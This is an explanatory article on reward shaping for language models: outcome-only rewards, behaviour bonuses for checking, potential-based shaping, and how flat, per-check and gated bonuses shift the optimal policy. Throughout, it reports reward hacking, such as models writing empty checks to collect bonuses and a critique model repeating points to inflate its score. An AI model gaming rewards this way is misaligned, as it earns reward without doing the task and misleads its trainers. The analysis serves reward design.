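# When rewards for checking or revising change the optimal policy

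## Outcome rewards, behaviour bonuses and the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it to improve performance in mathematics, coding and other work where a computer can verify the result. The score, called the reward, can depend on the final answer alone or also on intermediate steps, such as checking an earlier line, revising a draft or running a search. Developers sometimes reward such steps because good problem-solvers take them. Whether this bonus helps depends on how it affects the highest-scoring strategy. Some bonuses leave that strategy unchanged, but others let the model score higher by adding steps that do nothing to improve the answer.

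### A maths answer as a series of choices

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, treat a model answering a maths question as a decision problem. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling of tokens.

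The *policy* is the model's rule for choosing what to write or do next, given everything so far. The rule assigns probabilities, so the same policy may answer directly on one attempt and check its work on the next. The *return* is the total reward collected over one attempt. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many attempts. More than one policy can be optimal.

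In other uses of reinforcement learning, designers often multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1, which removes the discount. If the only reward arrives at the end, the return then equals that reward regardless of the answer's length, up to whatever limit the developer sets. A γ below 1 would give a long correct answer a lower return than a short correct one.

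### What the reward can depend on

An *outcome-only reward* depends only on the final answer or result. In mathematics, it might be 1 for an answer that matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) calls this kind of training "outcome-based" because the reward depends on the answer and not on the reasoning before it. The paper also notes that a rule-based reward can include a penalty for long responses. A reward with this penalty is not strictly outcome-only, since two attempts with the same answer can earn different amounts.

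A *process reward* is any reward that depends on the steps taken and not only on the result. Examples are the length penalty and a score that a trained model gives to each line of reasoning. A *behaviour bonus* is a process reward that the designer gives when a named behaviour, such as a check or a revision, is detected. The *detector* is the rule or model used to determine whether the behaviour occurred.

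Detectors can be very crude. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) measured self-reflection by counting expressions such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens. It used the count only for measurement, and the count rose alongside accuracy on a maths benchmark. If a designer rewarded the count, the model would earn the bonus for producing these phrases, regardless of what followed them.

*When2Think* (2026) uses a behaviour bonus that rewards the model for answering without explicit thinking, the opposite of a bonus for checking or revising. Varying the size of the bonus did not clearly improve the trade-off between accuracy and tokens, and larger bonuses tended to lower accuracy on the validation questions. According to the paper, this is because a strong bonus biases the model toward direct answers even on questions that still need reasoning.

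A method with "outcome" in its name may still reward more than the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that gives a single score to a complete response, with the whole chain of reasoning as input. The score may therefore depend on the steps as well as the answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, but even this training had a small process component. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward for a correct result and a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags. Neither part directly rewarded checking. The model's responses nevertheless grew longer and came to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches, while its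 accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a developer can get checking without directly rewarding it, though how much of that checking was useful is a separate question.

### Working checks and empty checks

A *working check* can change the final answer, and on some tasks it improves the answer more often than it worsens it. An *empty check* is text that the detector counts as a check but that does not affect the answer.

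Reasoning models often check their answers without changing them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 attempts from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. They used a language model to mark every candidate answer, then compared each one with the one before. Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on the easier problems.

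Some of that 90% may still be real checking. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total has really checked it, because the second addition could have exposed a mistake in the first. Whether a check works depends on what it would do over many attempts, including those where the first answer is wrong, so one transcript isn't enough to tell. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of the text they cut was probably useful, though part of the drop may come from stopping in the wrong place, since another model had to spot the candidate answer.

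### An invented example

The figures below are invented, and they make checking on hard questions far more valuable than Kang and colleagues found on average. A model faces a hard question and an easy one. On each, it can answer directly, do a working check before settling on its answer, or add an empty check. Each attempt allows 1,000 tokens for checks, and a second working check on the same question changes nothing further.

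| What the model does | Right on the hard question | Right on the easy question | Tokens spent on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60% | 95% | 0 |
| Working check | 75% | 92% | 500 |
| Empty check | 60% | 95% | 20 |

The working check lowers accuracy on the easy question because it sometimes overturns a right answer. This does not require the check to be any worse there. Suppose it turns a share *f* of wrong first answers into right ones, and a share *b* of right first answers into wrong ones. If the first answer is right with probability *p*, accuracy after the check is

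*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*.

Setting *f* to about 0.46 and *b* to about 0.056 reproduces both figures in the table. In a hundred attempts at the hard question, the check corrects about 18 of the 40 wrong answers and changes about 3 of the 60 right ones to wrong ones. On the easy question, it corrects about 2 of the 5 wrong answers and changes about 5 of the 95 right ones to wrong ones. With these error rates, checking raises accuracy only when the first answer is right less than about 89% of the time.

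*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related theorem for a formal model in which the checker accepts or rejects each step. In that model, reflection improves accuracy even without a strong checker, as long as the rates of accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones stay within certain bounds.

An outcome-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected return is the probability of being right. On the hard question, a working check has an expected return of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the alternatives, so an optimal policy runs a working check. On the easy question, a working check lowers the expected return from 0.95 to 0.92, so an optimal policy does not run one.

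If half the questions are hard and half are easy, this selective policy averages 0.85, compared with 0.835 for running a working check every time and 0.775 for never running one. The selective policy requires the model to tell from the wording whether a question is hard or easy. A model that could not do this would do best to check every time.

The 500 tokens don't affect this calculation because the reward doesn't penalise token use. A designer could add a penalty and the optimal policy would still check the hard question, as long as the penalty was below 0.0003 per token (the gain of 0.15 divided by 500).

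### Ties

On the easy question, a direct answer and an empty check both earn 0.95 under outcome-only reward. So does adding a second empty check, running all fifty that fit into 1,000 tokens, or choosing among these options at random. On the hard question, the model can add empty checks after its working check without losing reward. Many policies are therefore optimal here, all equally accurate but with different numbers of empty checks.

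Because of such ties, even a tiny bonus can change which policies are optimal. Where one option is better than another, a bonus has to exceed the gap between them to reverse their order. Making a working check optimal on the easy question takes more than 0.03 of extra reward, and making another option better than the working check on the hard question takes more than 0.15. A direct answer and an empty check are tied, so a bonus of a thousandth of a point for a detected check makes the empty check strictly better, while a penalty of a millionth of a point per token makes it strictly worse.

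Accuracy figures would not show the change, because the model gets 95% either way. The claim that a bonus "preserves the optimal policy" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that every policy that was optimal before is still optimal, or only that the new optimal policies are as accurate as the old ones. A bonus could meet the second, weaker condition even if no policy that answers the easy question plainly remained optimal.

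Outcome-only reward does not remove empty checks either. A model that picked up the habit in earlier training can keep it without losing reward. Kang and colleagues counted many unproductive reflections, as we would expect if models keep the habit, but working checks that found nothing wrong would look much the same.

Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits a difference between the reward and the designer's goal, earning high reward without achieving the goal. For example, a model is reward hacking if it fills its answers with empty checks to collect a bonus meant for working checks, whether or not it has anything like an intention to cheat.

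Yang and colleagues warn of nearly this case. They write that step-level rewards that look sensible to people can teach a model to imitate rigorous reasoning without doing it, for instance by inserting transition words or logical markers. They add that each extra reward component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### The policy that training finds

The task and the reward determine the optimal policy, but training may produce a different one because it uses only the attempts that the model happens to make. In the *DeepSeek-R1* runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. Suppose that in one such group, on the hard question of the example, eight answers include a working check and eight are direct. The true gap in accuracy is 15 percentage points, but with so few answers the standard error of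 the measured gap is about 23 points, so one group gives very little evidence of whether checking helps.

The advantage would show when averaged over thousands of groups. But if the model hardly ever writes a working check, there are almost no examples to average, and it can keep answering directly at 60% even though the optimal policy would reach 75%.

Kang and colleagues compared two openly released models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 points in the larger, while the contribution of later reflections rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points respectively. Training improved the first answers but left the checks about as useful as before. The comparison cannot show whether these models could have learned to check much better.

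### Aids to learning and parts of the goal

A designer may add a behaviour bonus as an *aid to learning*, to bring the policy that training finds closer to the optimal one. The designer wants only correct answers, and rewards checking so that the model will try it often enough for the benefit to show up in the outcome rewards. Such a bonus should be judged by accuracy, and it defeats its purpose if it shifts the optimum toward less accurate policies.

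The idea that an agent's reward can differ from its designer's goal is older than language models. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, treats the choice of an agent's internal reward as a separate optimisation problem, with success measured by the designer's goals. A different reward can help because of the agent's limitations, the "boundedness" in the title. An agent that always found the optimal policy would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's actual goal.

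Other bonuses *reward part of the goal* that a reward for right answers leaves out. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. They found that this slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. The bonus was supposed to change the optimal policy, because the developers wanted readable reasoning as well as right answers.

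The same bonus can play either role, depending on what the designer wants. Suppose a bonus leads the model to run a working check on the easy question, and accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. A designer who wants only right answers loses three percentage points. One who needs a record of the verification for someone else to inspect might accept that loss for a working check, but the empty check is useful to neither designer.

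A programmer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, believing that captures lead to wins, may get a program that captures pieces and loses games. Captures may help to win games, but the reward makes them a goal in themselves. If the designer would stop rewarding a behaviour that did nothing for the results, the bonus is only an aid. The designer should then want a bonus that helps the model learn without changing the optimal policy. A theorem guarantees that certain bonuses, which cancel out over the whole attempt, do not change it.

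## Bonuses that cancel out over the whole attempt

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the first task, which was only to stay upright. At each moment the program received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and on average it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

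In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then gave the program a distant goal to reach. An untrained program seldom reaches such a goal by accident, so a reward for arriving teaches it little at first. They therefore also rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The program rode around its starting point in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, according to their account as reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

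On each lap, the agent received a reward while the bicycle headed towards the goal and no penalty while it headed away, so every lap increased the total reward. The learning algorithm was working correctly, and as Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged, the reward function did reward this behaviour.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so moving back and forth gains 1 point per pair of steps. Given enough time, this earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. Subtracting another 3 points for each step back fixes the problem, because a pair of steps then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

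### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*. For the bicycle this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the system moves from state *s* to the next state *s′*, it receives on top of the ordinary reward

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

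where γ is the discount factor. Extra reward of this form is *potential-based shaping*. The theorem states that it leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. Every optimal policy stays optimal and no other policy joins them, so shaping does not break ties either.

To prove it, take an attempt of three steps that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Discounting multiplies the second payment by γ and the third by γ², so the extra reward over the whole attempt is

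[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)].

Multiply out the brackets. The first contains +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second −γΦ(*s*₁), and these cancel. So do the two terms in γ²Φ(*s*₂). Only γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀) is left. A longer attempt collapses in the same way, like a folding telescope, and after *N* steps the extra reward comes to

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The potential of the first state depends on the task, not on what the system does. If the other term is zero, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal. The term is zero if the designer gives end states a potential of zero. It also goes to zero if the attempt never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero as N grows.

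Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out this sum for attempts that end. Klassen instead presents a state-by-state proof, which shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best.

### The ranking of the other policies

It follows from the sum that every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies is unchanged, which is a stronger result than the theorem states. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is useful because training rarely ends exactly at the optimum. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the ranking.

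Preserving only the optimal policies is a weaker requirement, so more reward changes meet it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the 1999 result by identifying all the changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. For instance, a designer can lower the reward for bad policies without changing it for the best ones. In the invented example, a model gets the hard question right 75% of the time with a working check, and 60% of the time with either an empty check or a direct answer. Deducting 0.1 for answering directly keeps the working check optimal. But the direct answer, which used to tie with the empty check, now ranks below it, so a model that had not yet discovered working checks would learn to write empty ones.

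Suppose the ordinary reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a single question, a change to the reward preserves the ranking of all policies only if every right attempt gets the same total and all wrong attempts share a single lower total. Otherwise, two equally accurate policies could earn different returns. Across many questions, the gap between the two totals must also be the same for each question. The totals can differ between questions, which is why the potential of the first state doesn't affect the ranking.

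### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward does not have the potential-based form, then in at least one environment, though not necessarily all, it leads to a policy that is not optimal for the original task. An environment here is defined by its transitions (the rules for how states follow one another) and its ordinary reward. They write in their abstract that other transformations may do this "unless further assumptions are made". The course notes *Inverse RL* point out that the result depends on being free to choose the transitions arbitrarily. The notes *Reward Shaping* add that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about the transitions.

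The converse concerns a guarantee that must hold in environments the designer has not seen, so it does not show that a given bonus fails in a given environment. Suppose a designer adds 0.05 to the reward for any detected check, at most once per attempt, and never subtracts it later. On the hard question, the working check rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and the empty check from 0.60 to 0.65, while the direct answer stays at 0.60, so the same policies remain optimal. On the easy question, the bonus breaks the tie between a direct answer and an empty check, so answering directly is no longer optimal. A designer who trained only on hard questions like this one could use the bonus safely, but would need to know beforehand that all the questions were of this kind.

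### A cancelling bonus for checking

A language model's state is its whole text so far, so a designer can define a potential that depends on whether the text contains a check. The potential could be 0.05 for every unfinished text in which the detector has found a check, and 0 for every other text, including finished ones. With γ at 1, as is usual for language models, each bonus is the new potential minus the old one.

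| What the model does | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completes a check | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Writes a second check | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ends the attempt | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The total is zero whether the check was working or empty and whether the answer was right or wrong. If the potential rose by 0.05 for *each* check, the total would still be zero, with a larger deduction at the end.

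The last row of this table is especially important for language models, because a model can reach a given text by only one route, writing its tokens in order, whereas a bicycle can reach the same spot by many. A designer could therefore define the potential of a text as the sum of all the bonuses given so far, and then any bonus has the form Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), even a bonus of 0.05 for every "let's check". So for a language model, writing a bonus as a difference of potentials doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The guarantee comes only from requiring the potential to return to zero at the end of the attempt, or at least to reach the same number for every finished text.

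The converse also holds for text. Suppose A and B are finished attempts at the same question, and A's total bonus is 0.05 higher than B's. If a marking scheme scores B 0.02 above A and every other attempt far below both, B is best under the marks alone, but A is best under marks plus bonus. To avoid changing the best attempt under any possible marking scheme, a bonus must therefore give the same total to every finished attempt at a question, with or without checks, which rules out a net reward for checking.

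### Earlier credit

The designer can still control when rewards arrive. With outcome-only reward, the first evidence of whether a check helped comes when the attempt ends, perhaps thousands of tokens later, and is mixed with the effects of everything else the model wrote. A potential function can provide some of that evidence earlier.

How much this helps depends on the potential. The ideal potential, according to Klassen, is the expected return from each state if the system plays optimally from there on. On the hard question this starts at 0.75, since the optimal policy runs a working check. A model that commits to a direct answer drops to 0.60 and loses 0.15 immediately, so the difference doesn't have to emerge slowly from many right and wrong answers. An empty check leaves the value at 0.75 as long as the model still has room for a working one, so it gets no bonus, even temporarily. The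 0.05 potential is much cruder. It rewards working and empty checks alike and later subtracts both rewards, so the early reward can encourage empty checks even though the bonuses cancel over the whole attempt.

A designer who already knew the optimal values would have little need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues used for a square grid, where each step earns a reward of -1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was the negative of the grid distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they estimated the remaining steps from the number of flags already collected. They reported that potentials like these can greatly reduce learning time.

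Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain such speed-ups through the "reward horizon", roughly how far ahead a learner must look before it gets useful feedback. A short horizon lets the learner concentrate its exploration on a critical part of the environment. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested shaping on a humanoid robot and found "only marginal benefits in convergence speed". The potential-based terms were easier to tune, though, because they were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary bonuses.

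According to *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a learner which keeps an estimate of each action's value gains the same advantages without the bonus if the designer adds the potential to its initial estimates. A cancelling bonus therefore seems best understood as a first guess about which states are promising. Later experience can correct that guess, and the bonus gives the system no lasting reason to visit those states. Training that uses only the total reward of each attempt gets no benefit from the bonus's timing.

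### When the payments do not cancel

Most problems occur at the end of the attempt. Grześ describes an agent that can move from one state to either of two end states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so shaping makes the unrewarded end state the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

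Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the attempt ends. This "neutralises" the earlier shaping rewards, because the final step takes back any gains from a rise in potential and restores any losses from a fall. A later edition of *Reward Shaping* includes the same adjustment in its theorem for finite attempts, subtracting the potential in the last period.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the final step. This sounds similar but does not work, because in the checking example the model would receive 0.05 for its check and no later step would subtract it.

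If there is only one end state, it can have any potential, because every successful attempt finishes with the same number. The goal in Klassen's row of positions, for example, has a potential of 9, which does no harm. A language model has as many end states as there are finished texts. These include texts that the system cuts off at the token limit, because Grześ counts any state in which an attempt stops as an end state for that attempt. Suppose the training code takes back the 0.05 bonus for writing a check only when the model submits an answer. On a question that the model would get right 3% of the time, answering earns 0.03 on average, while writing a check and then rambling until the limit earns 0.05, so the optimal policy is never to answer such a question.

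The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one in the return. Suppose a designer uses the formula with γ = 0.99 in a training run that does not discount. Each token the model writes while the potential is 0.05 then lowers the return by 1% of that, or 0.0005. The 400 tokens after a check would lower it by 0.20 in total, more than the 0.15 that a working check gains on the hard question. The optimal policy would delay the check until just before the end, or skip it if that was impossible. The opposite mistake is to use plain differences in potential as the bonus in a run that does discount. The 0.05 the model receives early then counts for more than the 0.05 it loses later, so an early check earns a small net bonus.

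Advice often concerns actions rather than states, as in "check now". *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Wiewiora and colleagues extended potentials to depend on actions as well as states. The extra reward becomes γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*), where *a* is the current action and *a′* the next one. This lowers each action's value by that action's own potential, so two actions in the same state can lose different amounts. To find the optimal policy, the learner has to add each action's potential back to its value when choosing.

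Suppose the first choice on the hard question is between a working check, worth 0.75, and a direct answer, worth 0.60. To encourage checking, the designer gives the check a potential of 0.20 and the direct answer 0. The shaped values are then 0.55 and 0.60, so a learner that picks the larger one answers directly. Adding the potentials back restores 0.75 and 0.60. This extension is hardly necessary for language models, because a text plus its next token is the next state, so a designer can attach the potential to that state and use the ordinary formula.

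Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, provided that the amount subtracted on leaving a state is the potential it had when the system arrived. If a designer gives a bonus of 0.05 for a check and lowers the potential to 0.03 before the attempt ends, the final step must still subtract 0.05. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas in current systems the value estimates, the feedback and the predictive models behind the guidance all change during training. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how fast they can change before learning becomes unstable.

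### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

Advice is hard to express as a potential. A teacher can easily reward an action that looks sensible, but it takes much more thought to assign every state a number so that the differences between states produce the right rewards. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method meant to convert advice into a potential automatically. The adviser can give any rewards, and the system learns a potential from them while it learns the task.

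Behboudian and colleagues explain the procedure. Beside its main value estimates, the learner keeps a second set, Φ, which it trains on the *negative* of the advice. It then receives γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*) as extra reward. Once Φ has settled down, it satisfies on average

Φ(*s*, *a*) = −advice(*s*, *a*) + γΦ(*s′*, *a′*).

Rearranging gives

γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*) = advice(*s*, *a*).

The learner ends up receiving the adviser's raw rewards. The method was designed to do this, but uncorrected raw rewards also sent the bicycle round in circles. These potentials depend on actions, so the learner has to add them back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it only had to add back the *initial* potential, so starting that potential at zero made the correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues found that this argument was wrong because the learner must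 add back the *current* potential, which stops being zero once learning begins.

The problem appeared even in a test on a two-by-two grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser gave it a bonus of 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the learner using the 2015 method did not settle on the optimal route. Raising its initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 30% or 50% made no difference. A learner that added back the current potential found the optimal route.

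However, when Behboudian and colleagues replaced the bad adviser with a good one, which rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than a learner with no advice. Good advice drives Φ further and further below zero. The learner adds back the latest and most negative value of Φ, but its past bonuses came from earlier, less negative values. The correction therefore overshoots and discourages the moves that the adviser recommends.

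### Fading the bonus out

Behboudian and colleagues' own remedy keeps the reward unchanged. The learner keeps one set of estimates for the real reward and another for the advice, and uses both to choose actions. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt until it reaches 0. After that, the learner uses only the estimates for the real reward, so it can still converge on the original optimal policy, however bad the advice was.

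In the small grid, this method found the optimal route with bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than the learner without advice. Good advice also sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a moving cart. But the experimenters adjusted how quickly the advice faded according to how good it was. In the small grid, the best settings removed bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50. A designer who does not know how good the advice is would have to guess the speed, and fading bad advice slowly wastes training.

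A designer can put a behaviour bonus on the same kind of schedule, adding 0.05 to the reward for a detected check early in training and then lowering the bonus to zero. While the bonus applies, the optimal policies are those that maximise the reward with the bonus included. After it ends, the original optimal policies are optimal again, and the designer relies on the ordinary reward to undo any bad habits the model learned from the bonus. This is reasonable for some habits. Running a working check on the easy question lowers accuracy by three percentage points, so continued training on outcomes discourages it. Empty checks don't lower accuracy, so a model that learned to write them for the bonus can keep writing them after the bonus ends.

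## Bonuses for each detected check, with and without a correct answer

Bonuses that cancel out over an attempt give the model no net reward for checking. A designer who wants a net reward has to accept that the optimal policy may change, but can work out in advance by how much. The simplest such reward is a flat bonus, a fixed amount *b* for each check the detector finds, whether the final answer is right or wrong.

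### A bonus paid once per attempt

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the designer adds *b* at most once per attempt. A policy that never checks and is right with probability *p*₀ has an expected return of *p*₀. A policy that always triggers the detector and is right with probability *p*₁ has an expected return of *p*₁ + *b*. Checking wins when

*p*₀ − *p*₁ < *b*,

that is, when the accuracy it costs is less than the bonus. If it costs no accuracy, any positive bonus is enough.

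With *b* at 0.05, the working check remains the best option on the hard question of the invented example, as the previous section showed. A larger bonus would not change this, because both the working and empty checks receive it and the working check stays 0.15 ahead. On the easy question, the empty check scores highest at 1.00, followed by the working check at 0.97 and the direct answer at 0.95. The empty check adds 20 tokens but leaves accuracy at 95%.

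Suppose the designer improves the detector so that it rejects empty checks. On the easy question, the expected reward for an empty check drops back to 0.95, the same as for a direct answer, and the working check is now best at 0.97. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, because the model can no longer collect the bonus without running a check that sometimes overturns a right answer.

Most detectors will be somewhere in between. If the detector finds a working check with probability *d* and an empty one with probability *e*, the bonuses are worth *bd* and *be* on average. With *b* at 0.05, the working check beats the empty one on the easy question only if *d* is more than 0.6 above *e*. On the hard question, the empty check can win only if the detector is better at finding empty checks than working ones. A detector that looks for keywords might catch every "let me check that" but miss half of the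 working checks, because some contain only equations. The empty check would then win on the hard question once *b* exceeded 0.30.

There is a limit to the damage. The policy that was optimal before the bonus still earns at least its old return, and a policy that is less accurate by more than *b* cannot catch up with it. A flat bonus paid once can therefore never make it optimal to give up more than *b* in accuracy. In the example, a bonus of 0.02 would cost no accuracy on either question, though it would still put an empty check into every easy answer. (This is a statement about the optimum, and a small bonus can have more influence than its size suggests on what a model learns.)

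### A bonus for every check

The limit is much looser if the designer pays 0.05 for each check the detector finds. Fifty empty checks fit into the 1,000 tokens, so on the hard question they earn 0.60 + 50 × 0.05 = 3.10. Two working checks fill the same space and earn 0.75 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.85. The optimal policy therefore uses empty checks, which lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points.

Only a tiny bonus avoids this. A working check uses 500 tokens and earns 0.15 from better accuracy, plus one bonus. The same 500 tokens can hold 25 empty checks, which earn 25 bonuses. The working check earns more reward only if 0.15 + *b* > 25*b*, so *b* must be below 0.00625. Even then, the optimal policy runs one working check and fills the other 500 tokens with empty ones.

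In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to read two answers to the same request, criticise them and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. The researchers compared models' critiques with human ones and found that the critiques were flawed for about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of those made by a smaller specialised model. They therefore rewarded the critique as well as the choice.

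The first version of the reward was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. An extra point could raise recall but never lower it, so the model learned to write too many criticisms. This increased its training reward but made it worse on benchmarks.

They then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match a human's), so irrelevant criticisms lowered the score. But late in long training runs, the model began repeating the same criticism. Responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell.

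Repeating a good point might raise a critique's F1 score by raising its precision. A critique with one good point out of four has a precision of 25%. If the model writes the good point ten times and the scorer counts every copy, 10 of its 13 points match and precision rises to 77%. Wang and colleagues addressed this by telling the scoring language model to look for repeated arguments first, which corresponds to improving the detector in the invented example. A bonus given only for the first check doesn't need this fix, because a second copy adds no reward.

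### Paying only for right answers

Another common remedy is a *gated bonus*, which the model receives only if its final answer is right. If the model can receive it only once per attempt, a policy that always checks has an expected return of *p*₁(1 + *b*), so checking has the higher return when *b* is greater than *p*₀/*p*₁ − 1. On the easy question, with a detector that rejects empty checks, this threshold is 0.95/0.92 − 1, or about 0.033, compared with 0.030 without the gate. A bonus of 0.05 is above both, so the optimal policy still runs the working check and loses three points of accuracy.

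Gating does not stop the model from filling its answer with empty checks either. The table shows expected returns on the hard question with a bonus of 0.05.

| What the model does | Accuracy | Paid once | Paid per check | Paid per check if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One working check | 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.788 |
| Two working checks | 75% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
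| One working and 25 empty checks | 75% | 0.80 | 2.05 | 1.725 |
| Fifty empty checks | 60% | 0.65 | 3.10 | 2.10 |

With a bonus of 0.05 per detected check, the optimal policy is to write fifty empty checks, with or without a correct-answer requirement. Requiring a correct answer raises the largest bonus that keeps the working check in the optimal policy from 0.00625 to about 0.014, which is still far below 0.05.

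Gating removes the bonus for wrong answers, which matters most on questions the model usually gets wrong. A flat bonus of 0.05 can make it worth giving up as much as 5 points of accuracy on any question. The model gets the question from the previous section right only 3% of the time, so there it can be worth giving up all of its accuracy. With a gated bonus of the same size, the most it can be worth giving up is *p*₀*b*/(1 + *b*), which is 4.5 points on a question the model gets right 95% of the time, 2.9 points at 60%, and about 0.14 points at 3%.

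Wang and colleagues tested a gate of this kind. A wrong choice earned 0, a right choice earned 1, and a right choice with a critique close enough to the human one earned 1 + λ, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Output in an invalid format earned −1. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks. (Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 64.8%, which does not match their seven individual scores.) Rewarding critiques after wrong choices too gave an average of 62.8%, and not rewarding critiques gave 61.6%. So the bonus added about 1.2 points without the gate, and the gate added about 0.6 more. In the ungated run, critique quality levelled off or declined late in training. It is unclear how far a gate protects against the repeated critiques, because Wang and colleagues do not state whether the run that produced them used a gate.

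The gate removes the opportunity for abuse, but it also removes most of the encouragement to check on hard questions. A designer who uses the bonus as an aid to learning wants the model to try checking on these questions, where its answers are mostly wrong. On a question the model gets right 3% of the time, a gated bonus of 0.05 adds an average of only 0.0015 to the return.

### Ranking attempts and ranking policies

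A gated bonus guarantees that every right attempt earns more than every wrong one, however large the bonus. The model can still gain by becoming less accurate. In the table, fifty empty checks earn 2.10 and the working check earns 1.725, although the empty checks lead to a right answer less often.

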